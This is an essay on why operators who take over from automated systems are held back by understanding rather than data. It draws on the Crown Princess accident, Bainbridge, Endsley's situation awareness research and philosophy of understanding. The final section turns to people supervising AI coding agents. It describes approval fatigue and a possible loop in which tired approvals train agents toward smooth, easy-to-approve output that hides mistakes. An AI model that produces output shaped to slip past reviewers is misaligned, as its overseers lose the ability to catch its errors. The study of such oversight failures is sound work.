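# Why people who take over from an automated system are limited by understanding, not by data

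## The claim and the terms it uses

Automation is the use of machines to carry out tasks that people used to perform. In most automated systems, a person remains responsible for whatever the machine cannot handle. For example, a controller holds a chemical reactor at its set temperature, an autopilot flies a plane for most of its journey, or an AI agent (an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task of many steps) edits a program overnight, while a person stays on call. A takeover happens when the machine fails or reaches its limits and that person has to assume control of a task already under way. The person may have every reading on display and still be unable to say what to do. One explanation is that working out how the system reached its present state often takes more time than the emergency allows, and that even complete access to the system's data does not shorten the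 work enough.

The second officer of the cruise ship Crown Princess was in roughly this position on 18 July 2006. The details come from *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report. The ship had left Port Canaveral, Florida, with 4,545 people aboard and was running on automatic steering, at close to full speed, in shallow water. Its heading kept wandering. The captain and his deputy responded to the alarms by raising the autopilot's rudder limit from 5° to 10°, and left it on a setting meant for rough seas although the sea was calm. At 15:18 the captain put the second officer in charge of the ship's movements, and at 15:22 both senior men left the bridge. Two minutes later the officer saw the rate-of-turn indicator showing bright red, switched off the automatic steering and took the wheel. He meant to turn to starboard but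 turned to port. For about a minute he swung the wheel from side to side in widening arcs, until the ship leaned over to about 24° and threw people, furniture and pool water across the decks. The accident injured 298 people.

The steering, propulsion and navigation systems performed as designed in tests before and after the accident, and the autopilot's display showed both of the settings that had helped to make the ship wander. The NTSB concluded that the ship responded to the officer's steering in ways he "did not expect, did not understand, and was therefore unable to correct". Its investigators thought someone fully aware of the situation would most likely have held a steady course and slowed down.

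### Out of the loop, and three levels of awareness

Researchers describe a person as out of the loop when they have stopped following a task closely because a machine performs it. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) found no consensus on the term's precise definition, even within research on automated driving. A person can also be partly out of the loop. The second officer had been on the bridge throughout, but Strauch, who had retired from the NTSB, counts him as out of the loop where it mattered, because he had no part in choosing the autopilot's settings and did not know what they were (*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, 2017). According to Strauch, the officer believed the ship was properly settled on its course when he took the watch.

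Such a person lacks what is called situation awareness. The standard account, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a presentation on cockpit automation, Endsley describes level 1 as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, level 2 as comprehending what they mean, and level 3 as projecting what they will do in the near future.

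Suppose a cook goes to answer the phone and a guest takes over the stove. At level 1, the guest sees a pan bubbling hard, a high flame and a timer with four minutes left. At level 2, she works out that the sauce is thickening too fast and that the timer is for the pasta in the other pot. At level 3, she expects the sauce to burn within a minute or so unless she turns down the flame. She needs only a glance for level 1, but levels 2 and 3 take some knowledge of cooking. It would also help her to know things the stove doesn't show, such as whether the cook has already salted the sauce and whether the high flame was an oversight or the last step of the recipe.

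Levels 2 and 3, together with that history, make up situational understanding: grasping the present state, how it arose and where it is heading well enough to choose an action. It forms slowly, partly because of how people think. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on how operators acquire and interpret information. The guest can look at only one pot at a time, and she has to remember the first while she makes sense of the second.

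### Bainbridge's argument

The idea that a person cannot simply step into a running process is older than Endsley's levels. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set it out, mostly in the context of process plants. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to operators. The rest usually includes taking charge when the process behaves abnormally, which requires operators to make decisions based on what they know about the state of the process at that moment. Bainbridge calls this knowledge working storage, and distinguishes it from the simpler short-term memory that holds a telephone number.

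Bainbridge says that the operator in control carries in his head the results of predictions and decisions he has already made, including decisions about what he will do next, rather than "raw data about the process state". For example, someone running a boiler by hand might see on the panel that the water level is at 62 per cent and a valve is 40 per cent open. He also knows that he opened the valve five minutes ago because the level was dropping, that the drop should stop by ten past the hour, and that he will start the second pump if it does not. A newcomer could copy both readings into a notebook in a few seconds without learning any of this. Bainbridge also notes that where plants require operators to keep a log so that they stay attentive, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

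Knowledge of this kind takes time to build up. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from an automatic system in an emergency gets no such period. If he has to act quickly, he does so with minimal information, and he cannot draw on a wide knowledge of the plant until he has had time to check and think. Later in the paper, she restates the problem as the paradox that automating the process gives the operator a task that is only possible for someone who is already in control.

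The quarter of an hour is weak evidence. Bainbridge mentions it in a single sentence without a source, and it describes people who had time to spare and may have taken more of it than they needed. It also doesn't show how much worse operators did if they skipped the visit (later experiments timed takeovers directly). Her account of what working storage contains is better supported, since she had been studying how process operators think for over a decade. The paper has still been very influential. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works citing it by late 2016, though that doesn't show whether its argument is right.

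The operator may lack knowledge of the plant or of the automation's logic. Bainbridge's passage on working storage is about the plant, meaning its levels and flows and where they are going. Strauch reads the passage more broadly, to include the logic of the automation that led to the anomaly. Bainbridge comes close to this reading elsewhere, when she warns that an operator who disagrees with a computer will be unable to trace back through its decisions unless it makes them by methods and at a pace he can follow. The officer on the Crown Princess lacked both kinds of knowledge. He did not know why the ship was turning because he did not know what the senior officers had told the autopilot to do.

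### The takeover as a sum of times

A takeover can succeed only if everything the person has to do fits into the time before harm becomes unavoidable:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available

The time available starts at the first sign that the system needs a person and ends when it is too late to prevent the harm. The time to act includes both the person's hand movement and the machinery's response.

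The claim that understanding is the limit means that the takeover would have succeeded if the person had understood the situation as quickly as someone who had been in control all along, and that no comparable saving in another step would have been enough. Suppose, for illustration, that 120 seconds are available and the person needs 10 to notice, 150 to understand, 15 to decide and 20 to act, for a total of 195. A louder alarm saves at most 10 seconds, and more practice with the controls saves some of the 20 spent acting. Faster delivery of the logs saves nothing if the screens already show what is in them. Even if noticing, deciding and acting took no time, the person would be 30 seconds late. Cutting the time to understand from 150 seconds to 75 brings the total to exactly 120.

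In real takeovers, people can and do act before they have understood the situation. Anyone can respond in the time available by cutting the thinking short, but the choice of action suffers. "Time to understand" therefore has to mean the time needed to understand well enough to pick an action that helps, which depends on the actions available. Shutting down a plant that is safe to shut down takes very little understanding, but a pilot has no equivalent option because an aircraft in the air has to be kept flying. What the person does also changes the time available. Slowing the Crown Princess would probably have given the crew more time, whereas the second officer's steering used up the time they had.

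The inequality also shows where the claim stops applying. Some failures unfold within a few seconds and without warning, and Bainbridge gives the pressurised-water nuclear reactor as an example. She says working storage would be useless there too, and only a reliable automatic response will do. Understanding can therefore be the limit only for failures that are slow enough for an informed person to handle but too fast for a newcomer to work out.

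### What else could be the limit

Four other explanations compete with this one: lost manual skill, failure to notice, slow physical response and missing data.

Lost manual skill is most plausible as an explanation in the Crown Princess accident. Bainbridge writes that physical skills decay without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring may make the process oscillate when he takes the controls. Strauch thinks the officer's steering matched her prediction almost exactly. A trade-press account, Professional Mariner's *Sharp heeling of cruise ship caused by steering mistake, NTSB says*, reports that the officer had never before switched from automatic to manual steering. Some of what he did is also hard to explain by ignorance of the settings. Switching off the autopilot cancelled both settings, so their history then mattered much less than a feel for how a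 ship nearly 1,000 feet long responds to its wheel. When a junior officer warned him that the rudders were at port 10°, he replied that he was coming over to starboard, and three seconds later he put the wheel to port 30°. The NTSB found nothing in his training or background that could account for the commands and thought that stress had narrowed his attention. It could not determine whether his first wrong turn was a slip of the hand or a misdiagnosis.

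Skill, rather than understanding, would be the limit if people still failed at the controls after being given a correct explanation of the situation, or if recent practice helped them more than the explanation did. But lost skill also slows understanding, because an operator who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy input.

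A person may also notice a problem too late. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic control can make this worse by compensating for a fault until it no longer can. Strauch describes a Boeing 747-SP that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a steep spiral dive, and the crew recovered only seconds before it would have hit the sea. Noticing would be the limit in takeovers like this if an earlier alarm alone were enough to make them succeed.

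The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, allows a rough comparison of noticing a problem with understanding it. The crew entered "R" into the flight computer for a navigation point called Rozo. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a point near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked away from its destination. By Endsley's account, the crew needed more than a minute to notice that they were off course and then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened, which she classes as a loss of level 2 awareness. They turned back towards Cali, still descending, apparently with no idea how close the terrain was. Understanding took them longer than noticing, but one accident can't show how a crew that had followed the turn from its start would have fared.

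Slow physical response is easier to recognise. The rudders of the Crown Princess moved at about 3° a second, and the ship took longer still to respond. If a person chooses the right action at once and harm still follows, either the machinery was too slow or the alarm came too late for anyone to prevent the harm.

The remaining possibility is that the person lacked data, which is the case if supplying a missing reading is enough to fix the problem, without extra time to think. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles from its intended track, after the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position and did not signal the change to the navigation system. A clear warning might have prevented the grounding, although the NTSB also faulted the officers for missing other cues.

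When an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, its operators had plenty of time to work out what had happened. Alarms reached the control room in Edmonton, Canada, almost at once, but the operators and their supervisors misread them for over 17 hours, as Strauch recounts. They thought the cause was a column separation, a break in the flow that can occur where a pipeline rises and falls with the terrain. Twice they ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. A sceptic can fairly reply that the alarms fitted both explanations, and that the operators were finally corrected by new data, when a company employee at the site told them about the rupture. Either way, the time people need to understand a problem isn't fixed, because a wrong explanation can prolong it for as long as they believe it.

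Accidents rarely show which limit mattered, because several tend to act together. An experiment could separate them by giving two equally practised groups the same alarm, controls and screens, but letting only one group watch the process up to the moment of takeover. That group must not steer, because steering would also give them practice with the controls. If the watchers do no better, the claim is wrong for that task. If they do better, and a full copy of the record does not let the other group catch up in the time available, the claim holds for that task.

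## Why having the data is not the same as understanding

A newcomer who receives the whole record of a process still has to work out what it means, which can be hard even for a single storage tank. The tank holds 100,000 litres when full, and its level has stayed close to 62 per cent all morning. The inlet meter shows 55 litres a second, and the outlet meter shows 40. Since the level isn't rising, another 15 litres a second must be leaving by a route that has no meter.

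An automatic controller adjusts a tank's inlet valve to keep the level at 62 per cent. The level dips slightly, the valve opens further, and the inflow climbs from 40 to 55. A colleague may have opened a transfer line to fill a tank in the neighbouring unit, or a pipe under the tank may have split. Every reading on the tank's panel, past and present, is the same in both cases, but the right actions are very different. If a transfer is running, the operator should leave the tank alone, because shutting the inlet would empty it in about 19 minutes. If the pipe has split, 54,000 litres an hour are running into the ground, and the operator should shut the inlet and move the contents somewhere safe.

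Without the controller, the operator would have had an early hint. A loss of 15 litres a second lowers the level by 0.9 percentage points a minute, so the gauge would have read 53 ten minutes after the pipe split. If he had been working the valve by hand, having to open it further would also have been a hint. With the controller running, the level stays flat. Bainbridge writes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure like this, so that no trend appears until things are beyond control.

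Suppose the inlet valve can pass at most 70 litres a second and the split slowly widens. The controller can hold the level until the leak reaches 30 litres a second. When the leak reaches 35, the tank is losing 5 litres a second, and a low-level alarm set at 50 per cent sounds 40 minutes later. By then the leak is more than twice its original size and the valve is already wide open. Much the same happened to the Boeing 747-SP that rolled into a dive when its autopilot reached its limit.

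Bainbridge's remedy is for automatic systems to monitor the variables they control for unusual movements, and to "fail obviously". Human performance tends to decline gradually under strain, which engineers had considered an advantage over machines. She thinks computers should not be built to do the same, because a gradual decline is hard to spot. Her advice might lead to an alarm on the tank that sounds when the inflow exceeds the metered outflow for more than a minute while the level holds steady. This would be useful, but the alarm would also sound at every deliberate transfer, and the operator would learn from it only that 15 litres a second was unaccounted for.

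If the operator had only the tank's own panel, the problem would be a lack of data rather than understanding, and a flow meter on the transfer line would solve it. In a real plant, though, there is often some evidence elsewhere in the record, and the operator has to find it.

### Four million readings

Suppose the plant has 200 sensors, each recording one value a second, and the newcomer receives the last six hours of data, or 4.32 million values. Reading them at one a second would take him 50 days, but if they were plotted as graphs, he could look at all 200 lines in just over half an hour, at ten seconds each. Software could also remove every line that stayed flat.

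But the missing 15 litres only show up when someone subtracts the outflow from the inflow and notices that the level hasn't risen. This takes three readings, and there are about 1.3 million ways to pick three sensors out of 200. Software that removed the flat lines would remove the level, although its flatness is part of the evidence. Meanwhile, a pump that drains the pit under the tank has been switching on every ten minutes instead of every hour. A list of unusual events would include this along with a dozen other things, and the recent rain could also explain it.

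An experienced operator looks at inflow, outflow and level instead of searching through 1.3 million combinations, because he has an idea of how those three should add up.

### How people fit data to a frame

Psychologists call such an idea a frame. *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) describes a frame as the viewpoint, however minimal, from which a person starts trying to make sense of events. It can be a story, a map or a script. In the paper's theory, the data-frame account, people use the frame to decide what counts as data, and they change the frame in response to the data they find. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* describes this account as the theory that has gained the most traction in naturalistic decision making, the study of how people decide in real working conditions.

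*FOCUS*, a report for the US Army by Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), gives a longer version with six activities: seeking a frame, elaborating it, questioning it, preserving it despite evidence that doesn't fit, comparing it with rivals, and replacing it. According to the report, one or two key pieces of data are usually enough to suggest a frame, and people never start from more than three or four. They then build the frame from fragments of cause and effect they already know, because hardly anyone, expert or not, has a complete mental model of a complicated system.

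In the tank example, the newcomer works out that 15 litres a second are missing and remembers that this crew often fills the neighbouring unit's tank in the morning. The transfer becomes his frame, and he elaborates it by filling in details such as which tank is filling and when the transfer began. He finds in the log that the inflow rose from 40 to 55 litres a second three hours ago, and assumes that is when somebody opened the line. The transfer doesn't explain the pump in the pit, so he puts that down to the rain.

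He begins to question the frame when it leads him to expect something that doesn't happen. Over three hours, 15 litres a second comes to 162,000 litres. The neighbouring tank holds 100,000, so even if it started empty, it would have been full after an hour and 51 minutes, and the transfer should have ended. The log doesn't contain the 162,000 figure. He works it out only because a transfer has to end at some point, which gives him something to check.

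He can still preserve the frame by supposing that the inlet meter reads high or that the crew has moved on to another tank. Either could be true, and an operator who dropped every explanation at the first odd reading would never finish working one through. The danger is in explaining away odd readings repeatedly, as the pipeline operators at Marshall did.

If he replaces the frame with a leak, he also reads the data differently. The pump in the pit, which he had treated as background noise, becomes the best evidence in the log, and the rise in the inflow now marks when the pipe split. His goal is now to shut the inlet, not to wait for the transfer to finish. Someone who has never heard of the transfer line and doesn't know what the pit is for has no frame. That person has the same 4.32 million values but no reason to look more closely at one than another.

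Understanding also depends on what people set out to explain. Sieck and colleagues recount an experiment in which the psychologist Kevin Dunbar gave people a wrong hypothesis about how genes control other genes and asked them to discover the real mechanism. Participants who kept looking for evidence to support the hypothesis never found the mechanism, while those who set out to explain the results that didn't fit tended to find it.

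Sieck and colleagues used a real case from Kosovo in their own experiment. In 2002, US forces were escorting a bus that took Serb students to college, with one armoured vehicle in front and another behind. To save money, the commander reduced the escort to one vehicle and then to a guard on the bus, and had his staff report the number of riders every day. Ridership fell from 60–80 to 50–60, and then to 10, although the staff had tried to reassure the students in advance with demonstrations of aerial surveillance. It took the staff a long time to find out that the students' mothers were keeping them off the bus. Even their cultural adviser, a Serb by birth, had missed this. The daily count was accurate and up to date, but the staff had assumed that the students decided for themselves whether to ride, and they could not have discovered their mistake by counting riders.

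The researchers gave this story, without its ending, to laypeople, trained novices and officers with field experience. Overall, 73 per cent of participants recognised the fall in ridership as the central problem, and experience made no difference. Far fewer asked whether someone else was making the decision: 5 per cent of the laypeople, 9 per cent of the novices, 23 per cent of those with field experience and half of those classed as experts. Only three people thought of the family, and experience didn't help there either. Still, participants on average felt more confident in their understanding after talking the case through.

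This is decent evidence that people can notice a number without questioning the assumption they use to interpret it, and that confidence is a poor sign of understanding. It is weaker evidence about takeovers, because the participants read a page of text and had nothing to control. The study also compared people who knew the job well with people who didn't, rather than people who had been following events with people who hadn't. In an earlier round with twelve army specialists, experts and novices used much the same strategies to make sense of a stream of reports. The experts made more connections because they knew more, while the novices were more likely to dismiss important signals as noise. A pilot returning from a rest break still has all of their expertise but hasn't followed the last hour of the flight.

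### Knowing the cause and understanding it

Philosophers have approached the same gap by asking what people gain when they go from knowing that something happened to understanding why. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, describes a father who knows that his son has broken out in hives and can hardly breathe, and that the boy has just eaten peanuts, but hasn't connected the two. The father has to see which of the things he already knows explains the others, and he doesn't need another observation to do that.

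On the traditional view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, what the father is missing is knowledge of the cause. Grimm defends this view. Duncan Pritchard and Alison Hills reject it, because they think a person can know the cause and still not understand. In Pritchard's example, as Grimm retells it, a house burns down and a child asks the fire chief why. The chief says it was faulty wiring. The child believes him and, since the chief is a reliable source, now knows why the house burned down. Pritchard says the child still doesn't understand why, because the child has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

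In Hills's example, eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, and someone accepts this entirely on an authority's word. She may have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals raised in better conditions. Hills takes moral understanding to consist of the abilities to give and follow explanations and to draw one's own conclusions.

Jonathan Kvanvig also separates understanding from knowledge, but he is mainly concerned with understanding a whole topic, which he sees as grasping how the pieces of information fit together. In a case that Grimm adapts from him, a reader in a room full of falsified history books happens to pick up the only accurate one. Her beliefs about the past are now true, but they depend too much on luck to count as knowledge. Kvanvig thinks she could still understand the history. An operator who happens to pick the one correct shift note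 from a pile of outdated ones is in the same position. He can run the tank as well as anyone until somebody hands him a conflicting note and he has to decide which to believe.

Grimm replies to Pritchard and Hills that "knowing the cause" is ambiguous. A child may simply accept that faulty wiring caused a house fire and repeat it to his friends. Or he may see how the fire depended on the wiring, and so realise that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. Grimm thinks that seeing this dependence amounts to understanding and is also a way of knowing the cause. He compares this to arithmetic, where a person can trust a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 without seeing why the answer must be right.

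Grimm says that the fire chief, who knows much more, understands the fire better than the child does, but that the difference is one of degree. Someone chopping onions understands a little about why her eyes are watering. A chemist who can name the sulphur compounds understands more, because he can also predict the effect of another vegetable that contained them. Grimm points out that if understanding required the complete story, people would lack most of the understanding they ordinarily credit themselves with.

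Other defenders of the link between understanding and knowledge also make room for abilities. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills's conception is too narrow. The two camps therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest, but they still disagree. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, argues that judging whether someone knows a thing requires looking at how she came to believe it, whereas judging whether she understands it requires looking at what she has achieved.

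Smith's definition of understanding, from *Explanation, understanding, and control* (2014), probably suits a takeover best. To understand why something happened, a person must have an explanation of it and be able to form rational intentions from that explanation across a range of conditions. An operator needs this because his first action may not work and he will then have to choose another. Sieck and colleagues noticed something similar in their specialists. The experts talked about what they could do about a situation, while the novices treated it as a chain of events to work out.

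### What a briefing can pass on

Both camps would agree about the raw record. It contains only values, not the statement that a pipe has split, so a newcomer cannot take the cause from it on trust, the way the child took it from the fire chief. They disagree about a briefing in which the outgoing operator tells the newcomer, "The pipe under the tank has split."

Pritchard and Hills would say that the newcomer now knows the cause on good authority but may not understand it. The outgoing operator can check by asking him what would happen in a different situation, such as whether the leak will slow down as the tank empties, or what happens if the inlet valve jams half open. If the newcomer can't answer, he has only a fact and perhaps an instruction, and he will be stuck as soon as the instruction stops working. On this view, a good briefing gives the listener what he needs to answer such questions,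 but he still has to do some of the thinking himself, which takes time.

Grimm thinks that single sentence can be enough if the listener already knows how tanks work. An experienced operator who hears "split pipe" sees at once why the inflow rose and what would happen if he shut the inlet. The child couldn't do the equivalent because he knew nothing about wiring. Grimm also suggests that it may be impossible to really accept a statement about a cause without grasping at least that a change in the cause would change the effect. A listener who didn't grasp this would only be repeating words. If Grimm is right, anyone who accepts a statement about a cause from someone else also gains a little understanding.

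Pritchard could answer that this is far too little. The child may realise that sound wiring would have saved the house and still have no idea whether it is safe to switch on the lights in the garage. Grimm could accept that and say the child understands only a little. For a takeover, it hardly matters whether so little counts as understanding. One sentence may be all the newcomer needs if shutting the inlet is safe whatever caused the leak.

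Sieck and colleagues are closer to Pritchard and Hills. They write that it would be a mistake to expect analysis software to "directly transmit understanding", because people always use their own frames to interpret what they receive, even a finished diagram. That follows from their theory, but none of the experiments in their report tested such software. They may also underrate how much a speaker can help by naming a frame. A newcomer who hears the word "leak" doesn't have to search for an explanation and can go straight to the pump in the pit.

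Relying on someone else's explanation also has drawbacks. Bainbridge writes that operators who follow advice get no practice in thinking, and react more slowly and in a less integrated way than those who can generate the sequence of actions themselves. She gives no figures for how much slower they are. She also mentions research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have had to work on its meaning. She speculates that an operator might therefore not learn much about a plant from a display so clear that he never had to think about it.

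An explanation can also be wrong. If the outgoing operator says "It's only a transfer" while the pipe is leaking, the newcomer starts with a wrong explanation and a good reason to trust it. He will probably attribute the pump's behaviour to the rain for longer than he would have on his own. The outgoing operator can reduce this risk by also saying what would prove her wrong: "It should finish by eleven. If the inflow is still at 55 after that, look for a leak."

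## How understanding fades while the machine is in control

An operator who has sat beside the tank since six in the morning may know little more about it by noon than the newcomer does, even though someone who was there the whole time should not need a briefing. The second officer of the Crown Princess had also been on the bridge all along.

A driver who follows a satnav across an unfamiliar city can end up in the same state. She sets off with a rough idea of the route, and twenty minutes later the screen goes dark. She has been looking through the windscreen the whole way, but she can't say which side of her the river is on or why the satnav took her off the ring road.

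In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris proposed three causes for this, one of which is that attention slips. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* distinguishes two ways this happens. People can lose vigilance after a long stretch of monitoring and miss critical events, or they can become complacent, trusting a reliable machine so much that they catch its failures late. The driver becomes complacent and stops reading road signs because the satnav has been right at every junction so far.

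Another cause is a shift from active to passive processing. Kaber and Endsley describe a passive processor as someone who watches another controller's actions and agrees or disagrees with them, but doesn't plan, choose or carry out anything. The driver may read every sign she passes but never put the information together, because she never has to choose a turning. The remaining cause is changed feedback. Automation removes or alters cues that came with doing the job, such as the hint the tank's operator would have had from working the valve by hand.

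Lapsed attention and passive reading leave different gaps in a driver's situation awareness. A driver whose attention lapsed has missed the signs, so she lacks even level 1, the perception of what is there. A driver who read the signs passively has level 1 but not level 2, the understanding of what it means. An alarm that brought back the first driver's attention would therefore not help the second.

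### An expert system that fails

Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. Some people made every decision themselves, some left every decision to the program, and others fell in between. Then the expert system failed and everyone had to decide alone. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control beforehand lost less of their awareness.

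The loss was at level 2. People who had left decisions to the program could still report the basic facts of the situation, but they were worse at saying what those facts meant for their goals. This suggests passive processing, which Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause, because people whose attention had slipped should have missed the facts as well. This is an argument by elimination, though, and a laboratory session gives boredom little time to build up, so lapses of vigilance could still be the larger problem on a night shift.

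If they are right, someone who watches the process but never has to decide anything may understand hardly more than someone who was out of the room. The experiment suggested earlier compares a group that watches the process up to the moment of takeover with a group that doesn't. It would also need a third group, whose members make the decisions while somebody else operates the controls.

Other experiments on active and passive roles measured only noticing, not understanding. In his paper on Bainbridge, Strauch cites work by Wickens and Kessel, who found that operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked and monitored by hand throughout while a computer helped with targeting. In one condition the computer found the target,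 identified it and released the weapon, and in another it left the release to the pilot. Pilots who kept that one action responded faster on the separate monitoring task than pilots who had handed over the targeting completely. A small part in the work may therefore keep people alert, but a quick response to a signal is weak evidence that they understood the situation.

### Better understanding, slower recovery

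Endsley's later experiment with David Kaber complicates the picture. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divide a control job into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Assigning each function to the person, the computer or both gives them ten levels of automation. Five of the ten show the range. (Person and computer share the monitoring at the three middle levels.)

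| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Implements it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Kaber and Endsley's paper, published two years earlier, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty students had to remove coloured boxes that drifted towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They were rewarded for each box they removed and penalised for each one that got through. There were always more boxes than they could remove, so they needed a strategy.

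Every student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze at three random moments while the researchers asked what the student had perceived, what it meant and what would happen next. Freezing the task measures awareness because the answers are right or wrong, whereas asking people how aware they felt would only give their opinion.

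In normal running, the computer helped students most when it carried out choices they had made themselves, but that same help hurt them when it stopped. Students took longest to recover, and then dealt with fewer boxes, at levels of automation where they had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process, such as batch processing and automated decision making. Kaber and Endsley think these students were busy with future boxes and ignored what was happening at the time, including the failure.

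Comprehension was the only kind of awareness that differed between levels of automation, and the result was the opposite of the navigation experiment's. Students understood the state of the task better when the computer selected the options or shared in selecting them, including under full automation. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to workload, arguing that students who had to monitor, generate strategies and choose between them had little time left to look at the targets.

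Students who worked with automated decision making understood the task better than those who did everything by hand, but they still recovered badly. A lack of understanding did not hold them back, at least in this task. Kaber and Endsley attribute the poor recovery to problems with noticing.

But the boxes are a poor stand-in for a chemical plant. Everything a student needs is on the screen at the moment of failure. How a box got where it is doesn't matter, and no hidden leak could explain its movement, so a student who looks up has little left to work out. The experiment also measured awareness and recovery in different trials, and it was small. If the thirty students were spread evenly over the ten levels, each level had six failure trials.

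The results of both experiments may be right. The boxes kept students overloaded, so a computer that took over a decision gave them time to look around. An operator on a quiet shift already has that time. Taking over his decisions gives him nothing he lacked, and it removes his reason to think about what he sees.

### Routine gains against losses at failure

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues ranked automated systems by degree of automation, which rises as a machine does more of the work or moves from gathering information to making decisions. A higher degree of automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. It also reduced situation awareness, and performance was worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

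The losses were most likely once the machine went from analysing information to selecting actions. That agrees with Endsley and Kiris, since selecting actions keeps a person's processing active. It fits poorly with the boxes, where understanding improved at that same point. The overall pattern can hold despite one exception, but a designer can't assume that a new task will follow it.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the trade-off in realistic nuclear control work and didn't find it. Their result deserves weight because plant operators differ greatly from the students in laboratory experiments. Operators work in crews, follow written procedures and know their plant from years of service, and any of these might protect them from the losses that appear in a laboratory.

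Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, since the degree of automation had made no difference. Their reasoning is sound, because if extra automation brings no gain on ordinary days, there is no trade-off to look for, and finding no loss is weak evidence. But Jamieson and Skraaning still have a good point. If automation doesn't produce the same gains in a real control room as in a laboratory, laboratory results are an uncertain guide to the losses as well. Eighteen experiments provide reasonable evidence that people can lose understanding when a machine chooses for them, but how much trained crews lose in a real plant is still an open question.

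Some of the argument is about the levels themselves. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal issue in which human-factors experts respond to an article by Kaber. He acknowledges criticisms of the approach he helped to develop, including that levels don't address the right design question. But he still uses levels to propose that people should do more at level 3 of the car industry's scale, where the car drives itself under certain conditions, than the standard definition requires, particularly in navigating, watching the surroundings and monitoring the system. The driver with the satnav had given up most of these activities.

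### Flying by hand and keeping track of the flight

A simpler explanation for slow or clumsy takeovers might be that people's manual skills are out of practice. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues separated this possibility from fading understanding. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots could use, and graded their performance.

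The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks. Performance was measured, but the evidence of wandering thoughts is self-report, collected by asking the pilots what they were thinking about.

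This is some of the best evidence that loss of manual skill is not the main problem, at least for airline pilots. It may not apply to the Crown Princess, whose second officer had reportedly never switched from automatic to manual steering before and so may never have had the skill to lose.

The study also shows that pilots can lose both their awareness of the current situation and their ability to work it out without a map display. A pilot can lose track of where the aircraft is, what it has just done and what comes next within a single flight, by thinking about something else. The ability to work these things out without the display takes much longer to fade, and a briefing can't restore it. A pilot who has only lost track needs time to catch up. If the ability has faded too, catching up will take longer and the pilot may misunderstand the situation.

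### People who supervise AI agents

Developers who hand programming work to an AI agent are in a milder version of the same position. The agent edits files and runs commands, and the developer is responsible for the result. Most developers can stop the agent and take their time reading its code, so they are rarely short of time, but they still have to understand what the code does.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). An agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can review them. It also asks for permission so often that people start approving without looking, a habit known as approval fatigue. They become passive processors, much as Endsley and Kiris described. With less practice, their judgement and knowledge of the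 subject also weaken.

Mitchell and colleagues add a potential feedback loop that has no counterpart in a control room, though they don't document a case of it. Companies can use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve, and the next supervisor will find it even harder to spot a mistake.

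Their position paper has only thin direct evidence about developers: two small studies, a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. For the larger study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They gave far more attention to planning beforehand and to reviewing the result.

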